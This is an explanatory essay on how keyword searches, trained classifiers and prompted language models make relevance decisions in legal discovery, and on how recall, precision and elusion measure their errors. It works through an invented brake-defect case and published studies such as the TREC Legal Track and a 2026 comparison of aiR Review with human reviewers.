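# Explaining why a language model judged a document relevant

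## What a relevance decision is and what counts as explaining it

A relevance decision is a judgement of whether a document bears on a stated request or question. The answer can be yes, no or a grade in between. People make many of these decisions during document review, which means going through a collection to find the relevant documents. Medical researchers review documents to choose studies for a literature review, and lawyers do so in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other.

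Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022), in *An Uncommon Task*, describe discovery as a procedure that requires adversaries to cooperate. The company that holds the papers searches them itself, and its opponent sees what the company hands over. Those documents can affect the outcome of a case. In the Enron fraud case, internal emails that came out in discovery supported the shareholders' claims, and the defendants paid into a settlement of $7.2 billion. Lawyers call a document responsive if it meets the criteria in a request, and a responsive document must go to the other side unless some protection applies, such as the confidentiality of legal advice. "Relevant" is the broader word, though Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, note that practitioners often use the two interchangeably.

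Since about 2012, US litigants have used software to predict or decide whether documents are relevant, a practice called technology-assisted review (TAR). Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do the same work from written instructions. They can also give a reason for every decision, though whether those reasons are good depends on what they will be used for.

### A request and an email

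An invented case will help. Several drivers are suing a van maker after accidents, and their lawyers ask for "all documents from 2024 and 2025 concerning any defect in the brakes of the K4 van". Among the company's files is an email of 3 February 2025 from Ruth, a test engineer, to Tom in purchasing:

> Tom, the K4 is still taking far too long to stop in the wet, same as last winter. Can you hold the March order until I've had the pads tested? I'd rather keep it out of the weekly report for now. Lunch Thursday? Ruth

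Most lawyers would call this responsive, and the drivers would very much like to have it. It contains neither "brake" nor "defect".

### Three ways of deciding

The simplest way to look for such an email is a keyword query. A lawyer supplies search terms, say "brake" together with any of "defect", "fault" or "failure", and the computer returns the documents that match. In Grossman and Cormack's account of the practice, people read the matches and presume that everything else is non-responsive, which in effect means that nobody reads it. This query would miss Ruth's email but return a complaint about a brake fault on the canteen trolleys.

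A trained classifier learns from documents that people have labelled. They read part of the collection and mark each document relevant or not, and the program learns which words go with which label and scores the documents nobody has read. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) presents a procedure that needs very little human input. It starts with one relevant document, which can be an artificial one built from the wording of the request. The program adds 100 random documents, provisionally labelled not relevant, trains a classifier on all of them, and shows a reviewer the highest-scoring unread document. The reviewer's label is added to the training set, 100 new random documents replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats with slowly growing batches for review until the reviewer has found enough relevant documents.

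The program outputs a score. In logistic regression, one of the two methods that Grossman and Cormack rate as most effective for this work, each word has a weight, and the program adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Suppose reviewers have already marked some workshop reports relevant, and the program has learned a weight of +1.9 for "pads", +0.8 for "wet", +0.6 for "stop" and −0.7 for "lunch", with a starting value of −2.0 and zero for the other words. Ruth's email then totals 0.6, and 1/(1 + e^−0.6) is about 0.65. That is enough to put the email well up the ranking, even though it doesn't contain the word "brake". The program doesn't give a written justification with the score, but anyone who wants a reason can look at the weights.

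A prompted classifier is a language model that works from a description of what to look for, with no labelled documents from the case. Emory, Pickens and Louis (2024) give an example in *TAR 1 Reference Model*. The prompt states an interest in cows, quotes a sentence about a farmer putting out bales "for the bovines", and asks whether the text is relevant, yes or no. The model then generates a reply, and the software counts a "yes" as responsive. The model could generate anything, and Emory and colleagues offer "giraffe" as a possible reply, which a reviewing team could count either as not responsive or as a failure to answer that needs a further look. The approach is attractive because a model that connects "bovines" with cows may well connect pads and wet roads with brakes.

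The description is longer in a commercial product such as aiR Review, which Relativity, a review software company, sells. According to Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria*, users write a summary of the case, list the people and terms that an outsider would not recognise, and add five to ten sentences of relevance criteria. They try the instructions on 50 documents, compare the results with human labels, revise the wording where the two disagree, and later test on 50 more. The guidance advises against pasting in the original request, because requests tend to be too long and complex to give good results. This matters to anyone checking a decision, because the model judges whether Ruth's email fits a summary that the van maker's side wrote, not whether it falls within what the drivers asked for. It also matters that the model works from extracted text alone, so a photograph of a worn pad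 attached to the email would not affect the decision.

According to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*, the tool returns a prediction, a score from 0 to 4, a written rationale, a counterargument and up to five citations, which are passages from the document. The output looks much like a careful junior lawyer's note. For Ruth's email, it might include a score of 3 ("relevant"), a rationale that an engineer reports long stopping distances and suspects the pads, a counterargument that "pads" could mean something else, and a citation of the first sentence.

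### Counting the errors

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 documents in the van maker's collection are relevant. The review marks 1,200 documents as relevant, and 400 of those actually are.

| | Really relevant | Really not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Marked not relevant | 100 | 8,700 | 8,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains 500 relevant ones, and a review marks 1,200 documents relevant, 400 of them correctly. Richness is the share of the collection that is relevant, which is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the review found, which is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Precision is the share of the documents marked relevant that really are, which is 400 out of 1,200, or 33%. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant, which is 100 out of 8,800,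 or about 1.1%. In *How to Scale Defensible Generative AI Results for Document Review*, Traylor credits measures like these with much of the courts' acceptance of technology-assisted review (TAR).

Elusion is the treacherous one. A lawyer who reports that almost 99% of the discarded documents were irrelevant is telling the truth, and a fifth of the relevant documents are still missing. Recall and elusion have different denominators, as e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) points out: recall is a share of the responsive documents, elusion a share of the rejected ones. The two are linked by

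elusion = richness × (1 − recall) ÷ (share of the collection discarded)

which here is 0.05 × 0.20 ÷ 0.88, or 1.1% again. When relevant documents are rare, elusion has to be small whatever the review did. Had the van maker thrown out all 10,000 documents unread, elusion would have been 5%. In a collection with a richness of 1%, a review that found nothing at all would have an elusion of 1%, slightly better than the one in the table.

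This caused trouble in a federal court case in Illinois, which the law firm Sidley summarises. One party sampled almost 2,400 documents from its discard pile and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. At that rate, the full pile of about 660,000 documents would contain some 530 relevant ones. A further search then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. The special master, a specialist whom the court appoints to supervise discovery, thought the elusion figure might be misleading.

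The word "discarded" can also mislead. In many reviews the software ranks documents and people read the top of the ranking, so a relevant document can be missed either because the software never shows it to anyone or because a person reads it and wrongly says no. An elusion sample often covers only the documents that nobody read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a hypothetical collection of 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 responsive and 750,000 not responsive, and leave 4 million unread. Based on a sample, the estimate is that 80,000 of the unread documents are responsive, which puts recall at 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the documents that people did read indicate that only 225,000 of those marked responsive truly are, and that 300,000 of those marked not responsive should have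 been marked responsive. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

So a recall figure means little without knowing which stages it covers. When a keyword query, a classifier and a human reading are used in sequence, Grossman and Cormack estimate overall recall by multiplying the recall of each stage. Even if each of the three stages has 85% recall, overall recall is only about 61%.

### Right, convincing, faithful, contestable

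These numbers all measure whether decisions are right. When a decision comes with a reason, three more questions arise, which people often confuse: whether the reason is convincing, whether it is the real reason, and whether someone affected by the decision can use it to get the decision changed. Ruth's email shows how much the answers can differ.

Even whether a relevance decision is right has to be judged against a person's decision, and people disagree. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, no more than about 70% of what one team labels responsive gets the same label from the other. They attribute this to the subjectivity of relevance, not necessarily to error by either team. Ruth's email is arguable too, since a suspicion about pads is not quite a defect. If we take it as responsive, a tool that marks it relevant is right, even if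 everything else about its output is useless. The decision would still be correct if the tool's rationale were "two employees arrange lunch", Ruth's name in the case summary had actually tipped the score, and the van maker sent out everything marked relevant the same night, before anyone could object.

A reason is plausible if people find it convincing or if it matches the reasons they would give themselves. Suppose the tool marks the email not relevant and explains that it is "a routine message about the timing of an order, with no report of a defect". A tired reviewer will accept that, so the drivers will never learn that the email exists. Yet the decision is wrong, and its real cause might be that the model gives very short messages low scores.

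In a comparison published in 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave showed an expert a model's reasoning and citations for documents he had marked not responsive, and he changed his mind on ten of them. Cameron objects in *Gen AI TAR* that, with no second expert to review the first one's decisions, nobody can tell whether the model had caught his mistakes or its reasoning was merely convincing. Cameron adds that nobody checked whether the model could also have talked the expert out of correct decisions. These objections seem sound. Recall and precision measure the accuracy of the labels, and a persuasive explanation can make a label better or worse without being true.

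A faithful explanation states what actually produced the decision. If the tool really does mark the email down for its length, then "not relevant because the message is under fifty words" is faithful, though it is ridiculous and would persuade nobody. The decision is still wrong, and the drivers can do nothing with the explanation if it stays on the van maker's computers. But an engineer would learn more from it than from the plausible-sounding explanation about the timing of orders, because it identifies the fault. The engineer can also test it, for instance by padding the message with pleasantries to see whether the decision changes.

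Plausible reasons are often mistaken for faithful ones. Underwood, a practising lawyer writing on Relativity's blog, says in *Secret Weapons of AI-Assisted Legal Review* that rationales and citations "reveal exactly why aiR coded a document a certain way", but nothing in the output could establish that. The software compares each citation with the text given to the model. If it cannot find the passage, or finds it only in the instructions, it withholds the score and reports an error. This check usefully catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still have had no influence on the decision, and a reader cannot tell from the output whether it did.

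A decision is contestable if an affected party can challenge it on stated grounds and have it corrected. This depends on the reason given, who gets to see it, and whether anybody has the power to order a correction. Suppose a court has told the van maker to list a sample of its discarded documents with a ground for each, and Ruth's email appears with its date and the ground "outside the date range". The decision is wrong. The date shows that the ground is false, and the model actually discarded the email because of its length. Still, the drivers' lawyers can show that 3 February 2025 falls within the range in the request and get the email, which they couldn't do if the true ground were in a file they never saw.

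The van maker and its employees may also have reason to contest decisions. The 800 documents in the table that the review wrongly marked relevant may contain the company's trade secrets or an employee's medical history, and Emory and colleagues list such exposure among the risks of letting software do the first sorting. For those documents, the prompted classifier supplies material that people can use to challenge the decision. It usually supplies less for the discarded documents, which are the ones that matter to the drivers. aiR Review generally leaves the citations empty when it predicts that a document is not relevant, which is understandable because it is hard to quote the absence of something.

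### One decision and the whole procedure

"Explain how you decided" can also be a request about all 10,000 documents. An answer would describe which files the van maker collected, what query, training examples or instructions it used, who checked the results, and what recall they estimated. Emory and colleagues divide the work into five steps, which they argue are the same for any kind of classifier: fix the scope, have people label a random control set, refine the model against that set, classify the rest, and, optionally, validate the result on further samples. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, attribute the demand for validation largely to the opacity of the newer tools. Lawyers rarely questioned manual review, because everyone involved knew from daily experience what it was to read and mark a document.

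A complete and honest account of the procedure can still fail to explain the decision about Ruth's email. With recall at 80%, the email may be one of the 400 relevant documents that the review found or one of the 100 that it missed, and the percentage is the same either way. Likewise, a perfect explanation of why the tool kept this email is no evidence about the 8,800 documents it discarded. A court deciding whether a search was reasonable needs an account of the procedure, while a driver who suspects that one particular email exists needs an explanation of the decision about that email.

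How much a procedure tells you about an individual decision depends on the method. Anyone who has a keyword query and the email can work out the result by hand. With logistic regression, they need the weights and some arithmetic. A prompted classifier's instructions are in plain English and far easier to read than a table of weights, but nobody can work out from the instructions and the email what the model will return without running it. Even then, Relativity warns that scores can shift between runs on identical inputs, typically by one level, which is the difference between "borderline" and "not relevant".

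## Tests of keyword searching: a rule stated in full, with misses nobody sees

A keyword decision is the easiest kind to explain, because the query is the entire reason. Suppose the van maker's lawyers search the company's 10,000 documents with this one:

> brak! w/10 (defect! or fault! or fail!)

The exclamation mark stands for any ending, so "brak!" matches "brake", "brakes" and "braking", and "w/10" means within ten words. Ruth's email still doesn't match, because it contains no word beginning with "brak", and repeating the search won't change that. A document about the canteen trolleys still matches if it says "The brake on the blue trolley has failed again", because "failed" comes six words after "brake". A memo praising the K4's "faultless" brakes also matches, because "fault!" covers "faultless", though the lawyer who typed it was presumably looking for defects.

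The drivers' lawyers can challenge this term by term. They might ask to add "pads", and the van maker might answer that the word brings in another 340 documents, mostly orders for writing pads. Requiring "K4" would exclude the trolley, but also any email that calls the van "the new model". The van maker can report the number of hits, or documents returned, for each change, and the two sides can argue about whether they are worth reading. But a hit count gives no information about relevant documents that none of the proposed terms would match.

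The rule is also a little less complete than it looks, because it depends on the software that applies it. In *Experiments with the Negotiated Boolean Queries*, Tomlinson (2008) used a search program that counted most punctuation marks as words, so "within 15 words" covered less text than a lawyer would expect. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes a worse case, the 2008 prosecution of a State Department employee accused of taking gifts to speed up visas. The government had searched for "early or expedite* or appointment or early & interview or expedite* & interview". On the usual reading of "&" and "or", the last two parts add nothing, because "early" and "expedite*" already match on their own, and it isn't clear what the query's author meant. The query caught emails about dentist appointments, which reviewers removed by hand.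 The defendants complained that it was inadequate, but nobody could tell from reading it what it had missed. The magistrate judge, John Facciola, declined to decide and told them to come back with expert evidence.

### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how many relevant documents keyword searching missed in a large corporate lawsuit. The defence had loaded just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into an IBM search system called STAIRS. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into queries, and the lawyers graded the results as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. If a lawyer wanted more, the paralegal revised the query and searched again. A search ended only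 when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, a level the lawyers had called essential to the defence.

The researchers then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have needed to be enormous. Instead, they took random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own search results. Over the 40 requests scored (the other 11 served as checks on the method), precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% average is an upper limit, because the researchers counted no misses outside the parts they sampled.

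The lawyers weren't careless. About four in five of the documents they received were relevant, so the search seemed to be working, and they couldn't see the relevant ones it had missed. When the researchers gave them the same documents again without saying so, their judgements were almost perfectly consistent. They could recognise a relevant document when they saw one, but they couldn't predict how it would be worded.

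One request concerned an accident, and the query combined the word "accident" with some names. Many of the missed documents called it an "event", a "problem" or "what happened last week", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". Critics of the event tended to write "accident", whereas people who were involved in it and perhaps to blame preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". This is about the worst pattern of misses for an opposing party, because the query does worst on documents by people with something to hide, people like Ruth, who wanted to keep the stopping distances out of the weekly report.

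On another request, the researchers began with the phrase "trap correction" and found that some documents called the same thing a "wire warp" and others a "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and the staff who had tested it in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers searched for more than 40 hours and stopped because they ran out of time.

Blair and Maron also offer an arithmetical reason for the low recall. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the searcher thinks of a certain word and a 0.7 chance that a relevant document contains it, and the chances for a second word are 0.5 and 0.6. If all four are independent, a query that requires both words finds a given relevant document with probability

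0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

or about 13%. With five required words and every chance at 0.7, the figure is 0.7^10, less than 3%. The independence assumption is surely too pessimistic, since words about one subject tend to turn up together, and the paralegals pooled the results of several queries. Still, each further required word can only shrink the result, and searchers kept adding them because many single words returned over 10,000 documents.

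Salton (1986), a leading researcher on text retrieval, replied that the searchers could have found more by accepting lower precision, using either broader queries or the system's ranking function. Grossman and Cormack (2011) recount the dispute in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. Salton had a point about searching in general, though STAIRS could rank only sets of 200 documents or fewer. But the lawyers had no reason to trade precision for recall, because they believed their recall was already high enough.

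### Negotiating without seeing the documents

One lawsuit and one search system are not much to generalise from, and larger tests came only two decades later. From 2006 to 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the Legal Track as part of its annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Research teams searched the same collection to answer the same invented document requests. According to Delgado and colleagues, lawyers did more than computer scientists to set the track's goals. The tests of Boolean queries (the kind with "and", "or" and distance limits) used 6.9 million records from tobacco companies, many of them scans that software had converted to text with errors.

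For each request, lawyers played the plaintiff and the defendant and negotiated a query. One request was for "All scientific studies expressly referencing health effects tied to indoor air quality". The defendant proposed "health effect!" within ten words of "air quality". The plaintiff wanted any document with a word like "science", "study" or "research" and either "air quality" or "health". That query matched 858,700 documents by Tomlinson's count. They settled on any document with a word from the plaintiff's first group and "air quality" within 15 words of "health".

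Oard, Hedin and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, give averages for each stage of the bargaining over 26 requests:

| Query | Documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's proposal | 3,180 | 41% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 23% | 43% |
| First agreed version | 93,190 | 24% | 33% |
| Final version | 40,402 | 28% | 24% |

The plaintiffs gave up nearly half of the relevant documents that their own queries would have found. Part of the last drop is an artefact of the organisers' requirement that final queries return between 100 and 100,000 documents. But the final queries also did worse in 2007, averaging 22% recall against more than 32% for the plaintiffs' own. Tomlinson suspects that the plaintiffs did not realise how much they were conceding, which seems likely because they negotiated without access to the collection. Even with hit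 counts, they would have seen how many documents a broad query returned, but not how many relevant ones a narrow query missed.

Recall also varied widely between requests, which an average doesn't show. In 2008, the recall of the final queries ranged from 0.1% on one request to 88% on another, and a reader can't tell from a query's wording whether its recall is high or low. The figures for single requests are rough because they are estimated from samples. NIST warned of substantial errors in them and called the averages somewhat more reliable. The judges were mostly volunteers, many of them law students. In a small check in 2008, a second person agreed with only 58% of the first person's "relevant" labels.

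The methods that competed with keyword searching did not do much better. Most teams used ranked retrieval, in which software scores every document by how well its words fit the request and returns the highest-scoring ones. In 2007, 12 teams submitted 68 sets of results, and none of the ranked ones had a higher average recall than the negotiated queries when both returned the same number of documents. In 2008, 7 of 10 teams beat the queries on that measure, but the requests were broader that year. When the teams also had to choose how many documents to return, and the score combined recall with precision, only 5 of the 10 beat the queries. In Tomlinson (2009), merging the two approaches worked better than the queries alone. Oard and colleagues call the experience humbling for researchers who had expected modern ranking to win quickly.

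The most striking result for keywords came from another part of the track, where teams could ask a senior lawyer what counted as relevant. On one 2008 request, for documents about marketing cigarettes in shops, the search company H5 reached 62% recall with 81% precision, while the other three teams stayed below 20% recall. H5 had also used the most of the lawyer's time. In 2009, H5 reached 76% recall and 84% precision on a request about destroying or keeping documents at Enron.

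Grossman and Cormack use H5's 2009 result, and four from a University of Waterloo team that included Cormack, to argue that technology-assisted review can beat having people read everything. The five efforts averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision. Grossman and Cormack compared them with human reviewers, so the results don't show that classifiers beat Boolean queries. If anything, H5's result is evidence against that, because Waterloo trained a classifier while H5 wrote many queries with software help. Each query was narrow enough that nearly everything it caught was relevant, and together they were meant to catch most of the relevant documents. H5 sampled and reviewed 20,000 documents in the process and took seven to eight weeks. So a rule made of readable queries can have high recall, but the short list that two lawyers agree on in advance usually doesn't, and the long list that does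 is much harder for an opponent to go through term by term.

### Disclosing the terms and measuring the misses

Around 2010, according to Oard and colleagues, one side's lawyers usually chose keywords on their own and had the company's staff run them. Judges began to object. In a New York case in 2009, one party proposed 1,000 keywords and another refused to supply any. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck told lawyers to ask the people who wrote the documents which words and abbreviations they use, and to test the results. For the van maker, that would mean asking Ruth, who would know about the pads but might not mention them.

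A year earlier, in *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, a company used seventy keywords to find confidential legal documents and hold them back, but 165 of the documents reached the other side. Judge Paul Grimm faulted the company for failing to explain how it had chosen the keywords or checked the results. He did not consider the list a sufficient explanation without evidence of how well it worked.

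Both demands came up in 2024 in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by authors against the company behind ChatGPT. According to Sidley's summary, the authors wanted to see the search terms before the review and help choose them. The parties also disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion, and about how precise the samples should be. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered each side to disclose its terms but gave the requesting side no part in choosing them, because he feared endless disputes over wording. He also ordered disclosure of the validation method and of "end-to-end recall", which is recall across the whole process rather than one stage. The requesting side could ask reasonable questions about the validation, and the parties had to meet to discuss any dispute about it.

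The dispute over sample precision matters because a small sample can leave recall very uncertain. The authors proposed 98% confidence with a margin of 2 percentage points, and OpenAI proposed 95% with a margin of 5. By the standard formula for estimating a percentage, assuming the worst case of an even split, these require samples of about 3,400 and 385 documents. Suppose the van maker samples 385 of its 8,800 discarded documents, and 100 of the 8,800 are relevant. On average the sample will contain about four relevant documents, but anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. If the company takes the 400 relevant documents it found as given, one hit gives a recall estimate of about 95%, and eight give 69%. Over the same range, estimated elusion runs only from 0.3% to 2.1%. With a sample of 3,400, the recall estimate would usually fall between 76% and 84%.

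Checking the same sample repeatedly adds another error. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that when a review stops as soon as a sample indicates that recall has reached its target, true recall is below the target on average. In their simplest example, with a target of 50%, a sample of ten relevant documents and a very large collection, the expected recall is 0.5 × 10/11, or about 45%. They studied reviews guided by a classifier, but a similar problem arises when a lawyer keeps revising a query until the same sample indicates high enough recall. Drawing a fresh sample after the query is final avoids this problem.

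### A query and an instruction

The other side can also read and dispute the instruction given to a prompted classifier. If the instruction is to find documents that "report a defect in the K4's brakes", the drivers might object that this leaves out suspicions and ask for "report or suspect a defect". This is a more natural argument for lawyers than one about "w/10", and nobody has to guess which words Ruth used.

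The effect of winning it is less certain. Adding "or pads" to a query guarantees that the search returns every document containing the word "pads", but adding "or suspect" to an instruction doesn't guarantee the result for any particular document. The model may now accept Ruth's email, still reject it, or change its answer on some unrelated document. Keeping the wording fixed doesn't guarantee the same answer either, given Relativity's warning about repeated runs.

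How much this matters depends on which decisions change, and a simple agreement rate can make the changes look harmless. Suppose the van maker runs one instruction twice, each run marks 1,200 of the 10,000 documents relevant, and 1,100 are the same in both. The runs agree on 98% of the collection, but the second leaves out one in twelve of the documents that the first would have sent to a reviewer. The overlap between the two relevant sets is 1,100 out of 1,300, or 85%. Someone testing a tool should therefore report this overlap separately for repeated runs and for reworded instructions, along with any change in recall. The van maker can save the outputs of the run it relied on to show what the model decided about Ruth's email, but they don't establish what the instruction means.

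Human reviewers don't apply written instructions identically either, as the 58% figure from TREC shows. But the comparison is limited, because the drivers' lawyers can ask a reviewer how she understood "defect", and her answer is at least evidence of how she read the other documents.

So the query better explains a single decision, but it may not make the van maker more accountable. If the company discloses a query with a recall of 24% and measures nothing, the drivers can see exactly why Ruth's email was left out, but only if they know the email exists and think of "pads". If the company instead uses a model that nobody can inspect, but has a large random sample of the discarded documents judged and shares the results, the drivers learn roughly how many relevant documents are missing. That estimate is probably more useful to most litigants than a perfectly clear rule, because they can use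 it to ask the court to order a better search.

Sampling can still miss relevant documents. A sample of 385 from 8,800 discarded documents has a 4% chance of including Ruth's email, and if the van maker's own lawyers judge the sample, they may decide that a suspicion about pads is not a defect. Sampling works equally well on the documents a keyword query discards, so a party can have both a readable rule and an estimate of its misses, as the order in *Tremblay* required.

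## Comparisons of whole reviews: how often the decisions are wrong

Lawyers can use the same kind of sample to compare two ways of reviewing a collection. Each method classifies every document, an expert reads a random sample without seeing the results, and the researchers count how often each method agrees with the expert. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published such a comparison between a prompted classifier and a team of 24 people. It is the study in which the expert changed his mind about ten documents after reading the model's reasons.

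### One lawyer with a prompt against 24 reviewers

The 45,004 documents came from Mallinckrodt, an opioid maker whose files are in a public archive. According to Keeling's *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website, a responsive document had to contain evidence that the company had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. The test was hard because a mention of opioids, sales or promotion was not enough.

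One lawyer spent about 18 hours on the review with aiR Review, Relativity's prompted classifier. The other review followed the usual arrangement for a large case. A team of contract lawyers from the e-discovery company Cimplifi read documents in the order ranked by Relativity's active learning software, a trained classifier that keeps learning from the reviewers' labels as they work. The team spent about 1,123 hours over seven business days. An expert then read a random 1,000 of the 45,004 documents, without seeing either review's decisions, and judged 73 responsive.

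*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports its results with 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how much chance in sampling could have affected each figure. The document counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| In the expert's sample | aiR Review | Human review with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
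| Documents wrongly marked relevant | 160 | 73 |
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work on the whole review | 18 | 1,123 |

The recall intervals don't overlap, so the gap of 17 documents is unlikely to be due to luck. The precision intervals overlap, so the human team's advantage in precision is less certain. None of the intervals accounts for the possibility that another expert would have picked a different 73 documents.

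Relativity advertises the difference in hours as a 98% reduction, which is correct only if nobody reads the documents the model marks relevant. Keeling expects that people may read such documents before they go to the other side. Over the whole collection, aiR marked about 10,000 documents relevant, some 7,200 of them wrongly by the expert's standard, so without that reading the other side would receive thousands of irrelevant documents. The human team reviewed 31 to 40 documents an hour, depending on how many documents the 1,123 hours cover. At that pace, reading the 10,000 would take another 250 to 330 hours and reduce the saving to roughly 70 to 75%.

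### How the human review scored 100% on its own check

Before anyone compared it with the expert, the human team had checked its own work in the standard way, and the check put recall at 100%. Cameron considers this the result to remember from the study. The error arose in five steps:

1. The software ranked the documents, and the reviewers read 34,409 of them, starting with the most promising.
2. Whenever a reviewer wrongly rejected a relevant document, it dropped out of the set to be handed over. The software also learned from the wrong label, which would tend to push similar documents down the ranking.
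3. The team stopped reading, leaving 10,595 documents that the software considered unpromising.
4. To look for misses, the team sampled from this remainder. The wrongly rejected documents weren't in it, because somebody had already read them.
5. The sample contained nothing that the team considered relevant. With no estimated misses, recall is the number of documents found divided by itself, or 100%.

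By Cormack and Grossman's figures, such a check could have caught very little. The software put 34,409 documents in front of the reviewers, including 71 of the 73 (97.2%) that the expert considered relevant. The reviewers accepted 47 of those 71 and rejected 24. The other two were in the unread remainder. Even if the expert had read every unread document, he would have found only two of the 26 misses, and the check would have put recall at 47 out of 49, or 96%.

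The 100% may have been about right by the reviewers' own standard. They later read the other 10,595 documents too, but this could hardly have raised their recall against the expert, because they disagreed with him about so many documents that 64% was close to the most their labels could achieve. The check established that the software had shown them practically everything they were going to accept, but not that they had accepted the right documents. ACEDS's hypothetical collection has the same flaw.

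Redgrave found the problem because the expert's sample came from the whole collection. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single sample of the whole collection as the default for any review that combines several methods. When relevant documents are rare, this method requires a lot of reading. Here the expert read 1,000 documents to find 73 relevant ones, and the interval for the human team's recall is still 23 percentage points wide.

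A prompted classifier doesn't have the feedback problem in step 2. According to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, the model judges each document without learning from earlier ones, so a wrong answer about one email does not affect the next. But a badly worded instruction affects every document, and if the person who wrote it also judges the sample, their judgments may repeat the same misunderstanding.

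### Who makes the final decision

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who published their reanalysis in October 2026. Their main objection is that the headline figures come from two different tasks. In the human review, a document counted as found only if the software ranked it high enough and a reviewer then accepted it. In the aiR review, the model's label was enough. Cormack and Grossman call a review filtered if people make the final decision and unfiltered if the software does. They calculate filtered and unfiltered recall for both tools.

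| Recall against the expert | aiR Review | Relativity's active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered: a junior reviewer must also accept the document | 59.5% | 64% |
| Unfiltered: the software's selection is final | 88% | 97.2% |

The published comparison is between 88% and 64%, which come from different rows. If the junior reviewers had also made the final decision on aiR's selection, they would have rejected about a third of the relevant documents it had found. The human review's low recall therefore came mostly from the reviewers, whose idea of relevance differed from the expert's, rather than from the software.

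The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the software had to select more than three quarters of the collection to reach it, while aiR selected less than a quarter. Selecting three quarters of the documents at random would have found about three quarters of the relevant ones. By the expert's standard, only about 9% of the 34,409 documents were relevant, and Cormack and Grossman concede that an unfiltered review of this kind would probably cost too much to be proportionate. When both tools select the same number of documents, which is a fairer comparison, they find that the remaining differences are within the margin of sampling error.

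Cormack and Grossman also found that the 88% depends on how one counts the doubtful cases. aiR has a borderline label and an error label for documents it could not process properly. Recall reaches nearly 88% only if both labels count as relevant. Sending errors to a person is sensible, but a failure to process a document is not a judgement about it, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the model understood the legal test. Counting only the firm labels, "relevant" and "highly relevant", lowers recall and improves agreement with the expert. Cormack and Grossman measure this agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both aiR and the expert mark relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks relevant.

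| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
|---|---|
| aiR, counting borderline documents and errors | 0.275 |
| Junior reviewers | 0.322 |
| Classifier trained on 2,000 labels | 0.361 |
| aiR, counting firm labels only | 0.421 |

The prompted classifier has the best figure in the critics' own table. The critics give no confidence intervals for these overlaps, and with only 73 relevant documents, some of the differences may be due to chance.

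The classifier in the third row uses Scalable Continuous Active Learning, or S-CAL, which needs only a fixed number of labels. Cormack and Grossman trained it on the junior reviewers' labels for 2,000 documents, none of them from the expert's sample, and repeated the trial 20 times. On average, it did about as well as aiR at both of aiR's settings. Converting the documents into numbers took less than an hour, and training and running the classifier then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

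The classifier also agreed with the expert slightly better than did the reviewers whose decisions it was trained on. This can happen because training evens out careless mistakes. If a reviewer accepts nine similar emails and carelessly rejects a tenth, the classifier will give all ten much the same score. It would still learn a misunderstanding that all the reviewers shared.

However, labelling 2,000 documents at the human team's pace would take 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 for the aiR review. Junior reviewers' hours are presumably cheaper, but aiR also has a price, which Cormack and Grossman could not work out because Relativity declined to tell them how much use a subscription covers. Buyers do seem to regard such tools as cheaper than people. In a summer 2026 eDiscovery pricing survey (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both put model review below review by lawyers.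 That result doesn't help with choosing between a prompted classifier and a trained one.

S-CAL's clearest practical advantage is that it ranks the documents and estimates recall at each point in the ranking, so lawyers can decide how far down to go. aiR offers two usable cut-offs and no principled way to choose between them. Cormack and Grossman add that S-CAL eventually reaches 100% recall and aiR never does, but this is a weak argument because any ranking reaches 100% recall if lawyers review all of it.

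### The interests on both sides

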